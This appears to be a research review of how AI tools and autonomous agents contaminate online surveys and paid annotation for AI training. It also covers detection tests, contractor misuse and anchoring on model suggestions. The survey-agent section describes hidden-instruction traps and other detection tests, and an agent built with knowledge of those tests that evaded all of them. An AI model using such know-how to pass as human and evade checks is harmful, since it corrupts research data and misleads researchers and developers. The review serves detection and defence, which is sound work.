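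The highest figure for Prolific, 45%, comes from a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues and rests on much weaker evidence. It is the share of participants who copied or pasted something on a page with one open question. The team takes this as a sign of potential AI use and adds that many of the answers read like a model's. An earlier version of the article, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), reported "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". The newer wording is more defensible. Xu and Malkin regard the figure as an upper bound.

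The figures of a third in 2023 and a tenth in 2025 are not directly comparable, so they do not show that AI use declined. Summarising a medical abstract is harder than giving an opinion about drones, and some of the later studies discouraged AI use. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, still puts reported use in text-heavy crowd work at close to a third.

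### The dispute over survey agents

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) gave attention checks to an AI agent that answers surveys. Attention checks are simple questions that researchers include to catch people who are not reading. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

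Westwood thinks AI fraud is likely happening but says that nobody has a precise measure of it. He argues persuasively that such a measure is hard to get. Any count of agents depends on a test that agents fail, so an agent that passes is counted as a person. A low count may therefore mean that there are few agents or that the agents are good at passing the test. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, he also said that if a professor of government can build an agent like this, groups that hope to profit from it certainly can.

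The Association for Psychological Science interviewed two of Westwood's critics. Justin Sulik, a psychologist in Munich, said that just because AI agents can complete surveys doesn't mean they commonly do. Leib Litman, who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, pointed out that Westwood's agent took Westwood's own survey, not one fielded on a platform. Litman's earlier research also suggests that responses blamed on bots can come from people. A 2022 paper had attributed over 97% of its Mechanical Turk responses to bots. When Litman and his colleagues investigated respondents with a history of poor data, 96% used Indian English names for pictured objects, such as "brinjal" for an aubergine. The team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and met people who spoke little English and were trying to earn money.

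Researchers began looking for AI agents in real data soon after Westwood's paper. A group led by Stefan Van der Stigchel suggested that bots might already have entered one of its Prolific datasets, based on patterns in response times. A critic showed that these patterns were not enough to establish that bots were present. The group accepts this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but still considers such studies vulnerable.

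Westwood and Samuel Frederick published their own field evidence in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to identify AI, and called the contamination "real and substantial". Besides objecting to the classification described earlier, Rothschild and colleagues argue that Westwood and Frederick apparently didn't try known deterrents, such as asking people not to use AI, before measuring, so the rate they found is probably higher than a typical researcher would see. They also object that Westwood withholds his agent's code and that the audit was published without its questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis. Typing speed and pasting are better evidence of people getting help from AI than of autonomous agents.

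#### The study that Prolific funded

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint posted in April 2026 by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues, has the largest count, with 5,200 responses. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, they flagged as probably not human fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The preprint's abstract describes the sample slightly differently, as 13 recruitment conditions on ten platforms, and gives 11–16% for Mechanical Turk. The participants had high approval ratings, so the result may not hold for less selective samples.

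Even the flagged responses did not look like the work of language models, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the team ran AI agents through the survey, the agents did better than humans on nearly every measure. Gordon infers that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots. This is reasonable, but it cannot show whether the detector missed any AI agents, because a capable agent would look like an excellent respondent.

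The result therefore depends on the detector, which Prolific built. In its validation test, five agents took a survey 25 times each, and the detector caught all 125 runs. It flagged none of the 124 surveys that people completed. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes this as 100% accuracy, but a false-positive rate of up to 2.4% would still be plausible after no false alarms in 124 surveys. The human participants had high approval ratings, according to Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, so the test provides little evidence about how often the detector would wrongly flag careless people.

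The detection rate is the larger source of uncertainty. Twenty-five runs of one agent show that the detector reliably catches that agent, but the whole test covers only five agents, one of which Prolific built. If the detector flags 1% of responses and never flags a human one, agents make up 1% of respondents if it catches all of them, 2% if it catches half, and 10% if it catches a tenth.

Westwood objects to this number. He told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the study because Prolific has not made the detector available to external researchers, and he noted the company's financial stake in the result. Prolific funded the study. Gordon and another author work there, and a third once advised the company. The remaining authors are academics who said Prolific did not pay them. Westwood had declined an invitation to collaborate.

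Both sides withhold something that others would need to check their central claim. Each has some reason to, since an agent's code or the details of a detector would help fraudsters. But an outside laboratory could test Prolific's detector with its own agents without publishing how the detector works. Until someone does, the 1% figure depends on the company's claims about its own product. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now, but adds that the capability is real and will keep improving.

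### A public test on seven platforms

A later study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), addresses part of Westwood's objection. The researchers work at universities and have published their data and materials. They put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, a range of AI agents, and 893 respondents on seven platforms.

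The in-person group showed which tests were useless. People failed some of them more than 16% of the time, so a researcher without a human baseline would have reported a wave of agents that did not exist. Other tests caught almost nobody, human or machine. Five tests remained that fewer than 2% of the in-person participants failed and that caught more than 40% of agents running on simple instructions:

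- typing that is too fast, too uniform or too sparse for the text it produced, with allowance for autocomplete;
- a "reverse shibboleth", a question that a model can answer and almost no human can;
- two kinds of hidden instruction, in transparent text that only software reads, one asking for a particular choice and the other for particular words;
- reCAPTCHA, Google's tool for recognising automated visitors.

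2.4% of the in-person participants failed at least one of the five tests, as did every agent given simple instructions. With f = 2.4% and t = 100%, the formula gives the shares in the third column below. The fourth column assumes that the tests catch only two thirds of agents, which was their success rate against one commercial agent that a person assisted.

| Platform | Failed at least one test | AI share if t = 100% | AI share if t = 67% |
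|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% | 6% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% | 10% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% | 13% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% | 15% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% | 19% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 18% | 27% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% | 40% | 60% |

The samples have between 76 and 205 people each, so the shares are rough. For Prolific, anything from zero to about 8% fits the data, and its failure rate did not differ significantly from the in-person group's. The third column may also be too high, because people at home may look up answers or paste text, which people sitting with a research assistant rarely do. If 6% of honest online participants failed a test, Prolific's estimate would drop to zero, while Mechanical Turk's would still be 37%.

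Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also invited independent experts to build agents that would escape detection. The tests detected all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. The seventh designer knew the tests and could practise on them, and that agent escaped every time. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid one dollar. The group concludes that large numbers of undetected agents are unlikely for now, because nobody could earn money with them. That reasoning holds for fraud motivated by pay at 2026 prices, but the expense would not deter someone who wanted to shift a poll.

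Agents rarely failed the traditional kinds of check, which supports Westwood. But better tests exist, and participants on at least one platform pass them about as well as a room of verified humans, which supports his critics. Westwood's own agent remains untested, but the group built agents using an extended version of his instructions, and these failed every time they ran without human help.

### Where the figures conflict

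| Source | Date | Who or what it counts | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Summaries that read like a model's | 33–46% | |
| *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* | Summer 2023 | Summaries that read like a model's | | 33–35% (Prolific) |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Reported 2024 | People who say they have used AI on open questions | | 34% (Prolific) |
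| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | May–July 2025 | People whose keystrokes do not account for their text | | 9% (Prolific) |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | People who copy questions and paste answers, or admit AI use | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Posted April 2026 | Responses that Prolific's detector flags | 11–16% | 1% or less |
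| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Published October 2026 | People who fail at least one of five agent tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |

Most of the apparent contradictions arise because the studies counted different things. It can be true that a third of Prolific users have used AI to help with an open question at some time, that 8% or 9% do so in a given survey, and that hardly any have an agent complete the whole survey. Both sides of the dispute over agents agree that people use AI for help. The Prolific-funded preprint says its evidence that people use AI to improve their answers, especially on open or difficult questions, is in line with other recent work. Gordon and Rothschild also co-wrote the 2025 paper that put AI use for summaries at a third.

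The two studies disagree about how common agents are on the middling platforms. The Prolific-funded study found rates of 1% or less everywhere outside Mechanical Turk, including on marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found failure rates of 12% to 20% on Cint, Clickworker and Qualtrics, which is too far above the human baseline to be chance. Either their tests also catch people who paste text and click carelessly, or Prolific's detector misses agents, or both. The published data do not settle the question, but running both sets of tests on the same respondents would.

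All the studies found Mechanical Turk much worse than the alternatives, but their estimates of the gap differ. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so these figures matter mainly for judging data that researchers and developers have already bought.

### Multiple-choice answers and ratings

Developers mostly pay annotators to select answers rather than write them, but nearly all the measurements above depend on written text. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicted that workers would soon use AI for multiple-choice questions too, if they weren't already, but did not measure such use.

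Xu and Malkin used one of their multiple-choice questions to test whether participants had understood a paragraph. Every leading chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly, but only 67% of the participants flagged for AI use did, compared with 91% of the others. People who used AI for the written answers apparently answered this question themselves, without much care. The participants flagged in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* also gave less consistent answers on questionnaire scales.

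If annotators behave this way, their clicks would add noise to preference data rather than the model's own errors, which would harm independence less. But the gap Xu and Malkin found may have more to do with the platforms than with AI, because 41 of their 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and almost all the unflagged ones came from Prolific. The same problem affects their finding that flagged participants answered six of nine opinion questions differently, for instance by being more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces.

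The published figures of Zhang, Walatka and colleagues give a more direct indication of how many respondents write their own text but ask an AI tool for multiple-choice answers. One multiple-choice question carried a hidden instruction, meant only for software, to pick an unlikely option. On the six platforms other than Mechanical Turk, about 29 of 793 respondents (3.7%) failed this test after passing the typing test and the reverse shibboleth, compared with one of 211 (0.5%) in the in-person group. Careless people who clicked at random would sometimes pick the same option, so a few per cent is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, at least for AI tools that obey hidden instructions.

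The same study shows that contaminated responses can move an average rating. When participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the mean was 2.47 among those who failed a test and 1.04 among those who passed. On Mechanical Turk the mean was 2.33, far above the in-person group's 0.86, and it fell to 1.22 when the researchers removed everyone who had failed. Some of the difference may be sincere, since people who use AI for surveys have reason to find it acceptable. No similar measurement exists for most other questions, and in particular for comparisons between two chatbot replies. Judging two long replies takes more effort than rating one's comfort with drones, so annotators have more reason to ask an AI assistant.

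## What paid AI trainers and researchers report

The closest evidence on the contractors who compare chatbot replies comes from journalists' interviews with them and from a questionnaire for researchers who buy written answers from crowd workers. Contractors can explain why someone turned to ChatGPT and what happened when a supervisor noticed, which typing records don't show. But each contractor has seen only a small part of the work.

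### Removals from OpenAI projects

Cox reported the dismissals mentioned earlier in an article on the news site 404 Media on September 22, 2026. He interviewed three contractors on various OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which shows that a project can have more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor said that colleagues use AI "all the time", and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught."

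It's hard to turn "tons" into a number. A hundred dismissals would seem like a lot to anyone who saw them, but they would be only 1% of a project with 10,000 people. A count of dismissals would also miss contractors who avoid detection, and it would treat someone who used AI once the same as someone who used it for every task. Contractors also post doubtful examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI-generated, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes. But people only post work that already looks suspicious, so the answers are weak evidence of how common AI use is in ordinary submissions.

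The ban on AI help for contractors who review the work of others makes sense as a way to keep feedback independent. A reviewer who asked a chatbot whether a colleague's rating was sound would bring a model's judgement into a check meant to keep it out. Reviewers must also judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and must not tell a contractor why they suspect her, because telling her would make AI use easier to hide. But a contractor who has always used a lot of dashes can't defend herself if she doesn't know that her dashes raised suspicion.

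Mercor, which employed two of the three interviewees, told Cox that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. It did not say what it counts as confirmation that someone used AI, or how many people it has removed. OpenAI gave no detailed reply in the report, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

### Why trainers use AI

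In June 2026, New Scientist published interviews with AI trainers under the headline *People training new AI models admit they just get chatbots to do it*. HuffPost Greece summarised what three of them said under the pseudonyms Alice, Bob and Carol.

Alice uses ChatGPT for training tasks and does not feel guilty about it. She said companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts, but instead they pay starvation wages to struggling people and drop them when projects end without warning.

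Other reports support her description of the working conditions. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that some of Outlier's British job advertisements offered less than the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour, and that Outlier warned it might pay even less during onboarding. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter, turned to AI training when television work dried up (Longreads, 2026). Between February and April 2026, companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms. Mercor responded that it gives workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

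Low pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some OpenAI assignments reportedly pay more than $50 an hour, and Carol's main motive was fear. She told New Scientist that she was terrified of losing her income, so she began using AI to check her work for breaches of the guidelines. She then found it easier to run everything through a language model. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, and she uses one model to help write the scenario and another to help produce the accompanying files.

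Carol poses a different problem for developers than someone who wants to finish quickly. She started using AI because she cared about getting the task right. Her work may well contain fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones will come from a model. Strict guidelines and sudden dismissals may encourage people to use AI this way, because they make the consequences of an unassisted mistake worse.

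Boredom is another motive. A contractor who had used AI on OpenAI work said they had "needed a little boost" and did not enjoy the work or feel that it contributed to society. The contractor showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

People who have broken a rule have an incentive to blame their employer, so these explanations need some caution. Prolific participants in the survey described earlier gave milder reasons, most commonly that they wanted help expressing their thoughts. Suppliers could raise pay if that is the main cause, but if people are afraid of mistakes, suppliers would have to be more forgiving of honest ones. None of these reports shows whether either change would reduce AI use.

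New Scientist also asked Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham about model collapse, which he called a worst case that probably isn't happening in the real world, because even 10% human data is enough to avoid it. He may be right about collapse, but 10% human data would not be enough for testing a model. In the worked example with five annotators, a copying rate of 90% would put the model's measured accuracy above 99%, although its true accuracy is 85%.

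### How suppliers enforce their rules

Every company Alice has worked for had clear instructions against using AI and visibly tried to catch people who did. She believes the companies care but doubts they can stop it. In her experience, only the most careless get caught, because anyone else can tell the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Nobody seems to have caught her, which makes her confidence understandable, but she can't know how many other careful users have been caught.

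Bob used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did. According to an excerpt of the New Scientist article that Infrapink posted on a forum, his employer was Outlier and the monitoring tool was Hubstaff, which takes screenshots of workers' desktops at random intervals. Bob looked for ChatGPT in background tabs and minimised windows, and sometimes caught people by the names of their desktop folders. He said management wavered between light tolerance and an outright ban. A developer therefore can't infer from a written ban how strictly a supplier enforces it.

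Similar problems go back to the first year of ChatGPT. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore describes an Inc. magazine investigation into Scale AI, the data supplier that owns Outlier. Internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 describe large amounts of spam, including "GPT-generated thought processes", in Scale's programme to train Google's AI systems. Former contractors told the magazine that many spammers still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

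The documents advised Scale's supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI detector. Reviewers on OpenAI projects are not allowed to use such detectors. Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had clear safeguards to remove spam before delivery. Landymore's account includes no figure for the share of work that was AI-written, before or after those safeguards.

Suppliers also punish people by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale's spreadsheets labelled some contractors as "cheating" and listed others who had been "mistakenly banned". It is not clear that any of these cases involved AI. In an unverified Glassdoor review, *Deactivated without warning after being invited to a better project* (2026), an anonymous reviewer claims that Outlier closed their account for four violations, including AI-generated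 content. The reviewer suspects that Outlier's own AI suggestion tool triggered that charge.

No AI developer or data supplier appears to have published what share of its paid trainers it found using AI, or what share of their ratings involved it. The closest figure is from the study that Prolific funded, but it counts survey responses that probably did not come from humans, rather than trainers who get help from AI. If a supplier published how many trainers it had dismissed for using AI, the number would still depend on how hard it looked. To calculate a useful rate, a company would have to check a random sample of submitted work and estimate how much AI use its reviewers miss.

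### Bad ratings on purpose

A fourth contractor, who has trained models for several AI companies, told Cox about sometimes choosing the worst reply on purpose and sometimes choosing at random without reading. The contractor was not sure this made much difference, because hundreds of other people also rate the results.

The arithmetic mostly supports that doubt, and it also shows how sabotage differs from copying. Suppose that 80% of honest raters prefer reply A to reply B, and that 5% of all raters pick whichever reply they think is worse. The share choosing A falls to

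0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77.

Under the earlier formula for reward models, A's lead in score shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21. The reward model still ranks A first, and would until half of the raters were saboteurs. Random clicking does less damage, with 78.5% choosing A.

Now suppose that honest raters are evenly divided between the two replies. Sabotage leaves the split at 50%, because the reversed choices are also evenly divided. But if 5% of raters instead copy an AI assistant that picks A, the share choosing A rises to 52.5%. Copying can add a preference raters never had, whereas sabotage weakens the preferences they already have. Small amounts of copying are therefore the greater threat to independence, even though the person who copies may mean no harm.

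### A survey of researchers

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology or related fields, between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 155, 100 had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 58 had used such studies to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train machine-learning models. Their experience is therefore relevant to human feedback, though few of them probably hired the contractors in the press reports.

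Of the 100, 44 said they had observed AI-written answers in their data. They relied on these signals, and could name more than one:

| Signal | Researchers (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Writing style typical of AI | 28 |
| Unusually fast completion | 28 |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 19 |
| Very similar answers from several workers | 14 |
| Markup formatting, such as symbols for bold text | 14 |
| Close resemblance to known model output | 13 |
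| Workers who said they had used AI | 9 |
| Automatic detectors | 5 |

Few of these signals are proof. A worker may finish quickly because she is careless, or may write fluent, generic answers without AI. The disclosures are the best evidence, but only nine researchers had them. The 56 researchers who observed no AI use may have missed it. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that 60% of researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience had observed AI use, a higher share than among those with one or two years. Experienced researchers may be better at noticing AI use, but they have probably also run more studies in which it could occur.

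The 44% is a share of researchers, and is compatible with almost any share of AI-written answers. Suppose each researcher has collected 580 answers, one in a thousand of them is AI-written, and she recognises every one. The chance that she has seen at least one is

1 − 0.999^580 ≈ 0.44.

A researcher who never checks could report no AI use even if her workers copy a third of their answers from AI. The results are also uncertain because researchers who consider AI use a problem were more likely to take part.

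Of the 44 researchers who observed AI use, 41 had expected it. Of those, 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning or attention checks. The other ten had done nothing, and five of them were unsure what to do. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed admitted to using generative AI for parts of their own survey answers, though the instructions did not forbid it.

The researchers varied in how they treated workers they suspected. Seventeen rejected submissions, seventeen blocked workers, seven withheld payment, and thirteen took no action. Because the signals are unreliable, the stricter responses probably cost some honest workers their pay.

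The researchers also handled suspect answers in different ways, and some used more than one method. Twenty-five removed the answers, 12 kept them with a label, 11 analysed them separately, and six kept them without any special treatment. Anyone who later trained or tested a model on those six researchers' data could not tell which answers the researchers had suspected.

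## Experiments in which annotators see a model's suggestions

In many annotation projects, a model proposes a label for each item and the annotator accepts or corrects it, a practice called pre-annotation. Because the project supplies the suggestions, researchers know exactly what each annotator saw. They can measure anchoring directly by comparing these annotators' labels with those of people who worked on the same items without suggestions.

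### Suggested labels on a subjective task

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators from Prolific produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations held in 2022, in which New York residents talked about vaccines and the help they had received during the Covid-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for these conversations, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives had affected a health decision. Annotators ticked every label that applied. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

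The control group worked without suggestions. Three other groups saw the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for each excerpt. One group saw them in a line of text that began "Suggested tags", another saw the same line with the words "from AI" added, and the last saw the suggested labels already highlighted in the interface. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They also repeated it with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from a series of conversations in Boston, which had its own list of 41 labels.

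The suggestions did not save time. In the New York task, annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without help, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds with Llama's. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for some of the extra time. They felt more confident than the control group and thought they understood the task better, but they failed basic comprehension questions about as often. Those failure rates are weak evidence of how well people handled the harder labels, because the researchers had picked questions on which nearly everyone in a pilot agreed.

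Annotators were much more likely to choose GPT-4's labels when they saw them as suggestions. A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. All five chose 8% of the labels without the suggestions and 28% to 38% with them. Unanimity was most common when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance.

Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The groups that saw GPT-4's labels accepted them at rates within six percentage points of each other and found them about equally helpful. The annotators who saw no mention of AI may have guessed that software was involved, so the experiment cannot show how they would have treated suggestions from a person. It does suggest that an on-screen disclosure does little to prevent anchoring.

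These choices changed the findings about the residents. Without suggestions, the majority of annotators found only four excerpts in which a speaker had based a vaccine decision on data. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, the majority found 19. A health department using the first set of labels would conclude that data hardly mattered to these residents, but with the second set it would count data among their main personal motives.

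### Scoring a model against labels it helped to make

Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels as an answer key and scored each model with F1, a standard measure for labels that apply to only a few items. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key, with recall, the share of the answer key's labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × hits / (model's labels + answer key's labels).

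A hit is an excerpt that has the label in both sets. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The label "Health Education & Support" applies when a speaker says that community health educators affected a health decision. Unaided annotators applied it to 13 excerpts by majority vote. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.20 when measured against those labels and 0.76 when measured against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text.

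The following counts reproduce both scores, though all except the 13 are hypothetical. Suppose GPT-4 proposed the label for 28 excerpts, and only four of these were among the 13. Its score is then 2 × 4 / (28 + 13) ≈ 0.20. If annotators who see the suggestions apply the label to 22 excerpts, including 19 of the 28, the score becomes 2 × 19 / (28 + 22) = 0.76. The score rises because the answer key changed, even though GPT-4's 28 labels are the same in both calculations.

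The rise of 0.56 was GPT-4's largest. Averaged over all 20 labels, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was scored against labels made with its own help. For one label, "Discussion of post-pandemic future", GPT-4 scored 0.81 with either answer key. People and the model already largely agreed about that label, so suggestions had less room to bring them closer.

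Part of the rise in F1 may have occurred because the suggestions made the labels more accurate. The unaided annotators often disagreed with each other, and someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that a suggestion would bring to her attention. Scoring Llama against the labels made with GPT-4's help would test this, because Llama's score should also improve if the suggestions mainly corrected oversights. The paper's tables do not give that score.

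Even that test would not be conclusive, because the models interpret the labels in a similar way that people do not share. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, well above the 0.44 it scored against those of unaided people. Its score could therefore rise because GPT-4 influenced the annotators, even if their labels became no more accurate. In either case, the 0.79 is little evidence of GPT-4's quality. Annotators accepted most of its suggestions, so it would have scored well whether they were right or merely plausible.

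The annotators were crowd workers without special knowledge of the communities, and the version of GPT-4 was from 2023. Experts might reject more suggestions, and more of a newer model's suggestions might be worth accepting.

### Tasks with a checkable answer

When a task has a reliable answer key, researchers can separate the items the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Anchoring should raise annotators' accuracy where the model is right and lower it where the model is wrong, as copying did in the worked example.

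*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks resembled the work of supervising AI systems, such as checking facts, spotting lies and recognising unsafe plans. The 416 raters, recruited through Prolific, worked either alone or with one of two kinds of AI help. Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, while Google's Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer.

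Raters' average accuracy changed little, from 62.5% alone to 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and on those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gains on the items the models got right offset most of the loss with Sonnet and more than offset the loss with Gemini.

These figures also show that the raters' errors became more alike. When raters worked alone, about 59% of their wrong answers were on items that Sonnet also got wrong. With Sonnet's help, that share rose to about 72%, although the total number of wrong answers barely changed. Accuracy fell on detailed unsafe plans, where raters gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time alone, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's.

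Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The assistants also had no web search, while the versions of the models used for comparison could search on the two factual datasets. This may help explain why accuracy on one of those datasets fell by 26 points with Sonnet's help. The losses on items the models got wrong still appeared with both assistants, and anchoring is the most natural explanation.

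Experts move towards suggestions as well. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first did this alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen.

Researchers who study advice measure this kind of movement by

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

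If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI system says 40%, and her final estimate is 30%, the weight is 10 / 20 = 0.5. In a statistical model of all the estimates, the AI system's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier figure did. Averaging two good estimates is often sensible, and the experts became more accurate overall. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinically important threshold of 25% moved to the wrong side, where the AI system's estimate was.

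Some of those experts might have changed their minds anyway, because such estimates vary from one occasion to the next. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so the 7% may overstate the harm. More experienced experts relied less on the AI system, and experts relied on it more under time pressure. Paid annotators usually have less experience than these pathologists, and many also work under time pressure.

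#### Which errors people catch

Annotators may find an answer hard to check even when a right answer exists. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 crowd workers tables from company reports showing greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a statement that gave one figure "according to the AI", and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves to control the errors.

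Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could recognize only by understanding the reporting rules. The experiment shows which of a model's errors human reviewers are likely to miss, but it had no group without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made by themselves.

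Additional reviewers would widen the gap. If five people checked each figure, and each had the same chance of catching the error independently of the others, then by the formula for majority votes given earlier, a majority would catch about 96% of the swapped digits but only 18% of the errors that require knowledge of the rules to spot. A developer who tested the review process with obvious mistakes would greatly overestimate how many subtle ones it catches.

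This makes the distinction between subjective and factual tasks less clear. People readily accepted suggestions in both, and having an easy way to check a suggestion seems to protect annotators from adopting its errors. The main advantage of factual tasks is that researchers can discover the shared errors afterwards.

### The case for assistance

Supporters of pre-annotation expect it to make labelling cheaper, more consistent and more accurate. Beck and colleagues cite work by Mikulová and others (2023) in which it reduced time and cost, but Schroeder and colleagues found no saving. A reviewer who reads an item carefully enough to reject a bad label has already done most of the work of labelling it, so projects that save a lot of time may do so partly because people have stopped checking.

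Greater consistency is poor evidence of quality here, because shared suggestions raise agreement whether they are right or wrong.

Greater accuracy is the best argument for showing annotators a model's suggestions. Both kinds of help that Shi and colleagues tested raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of questions about bias and fairness. A developer would be unwise to refuse such a gain unless the labels are meant to test the model that made the suggestions or to supply a separate human opinion.

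Assistance also does not always make annotations more uniform. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) studied five people with experience in FrameNet, a project that labels words by the kind of scene they bring to mind. Buying and selling, for example, describe the same transaction from different perspectives. The annotators first labelled sentences from Brazilian television news without assistance, then corrected a language model's labels for a different set of sentences. In the second phase, they used a greater variety of labels and covered about as much of the text.

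This evidence is modest because the study had five annotators and used different sentences in each phase. A model can also suggest labels that nobody would have thought of and still pass on its mistakes. Belcavello and colleagues describe an experiment by Rehbein and others (2009) that looked at mistakes directly by comparing FrameNet labels with a reference set. Pre-annotation improved the labels, and annotators made the same kinds of mistakes with and without it. Showing annotators suggestions therefore often causes anchoring, but not always.

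### Changing what annotators see, and when

Schroeder and colleagues thought that offering annotators alternatives, instead of a single set of labels, might reduce anchoring. The three candidates from Sonnet are a test of that idea. Shi and colleagues showed them in random order and hid the model's confidence, so that raters would not simply pick its top candidate. This did not work well. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection task and 16% of the time on a task about emotional conversations.

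Withholding the AI's verdict has worked better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers compared unaided raters with nine groups who saw different parts of this output. They focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

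Raters who saw just the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. This was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy over no help. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the fact-checker was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

The table compares changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to unaided raters. Jain and colleagues report figures for individual raters and Shi and colleagues for groups of three, so the sizes of the changes are only roughly comparable.

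| What raters saw | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Subtasks, mostly filled in already (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | about +13 to +15 | Significantly lower |
| Search results and evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |

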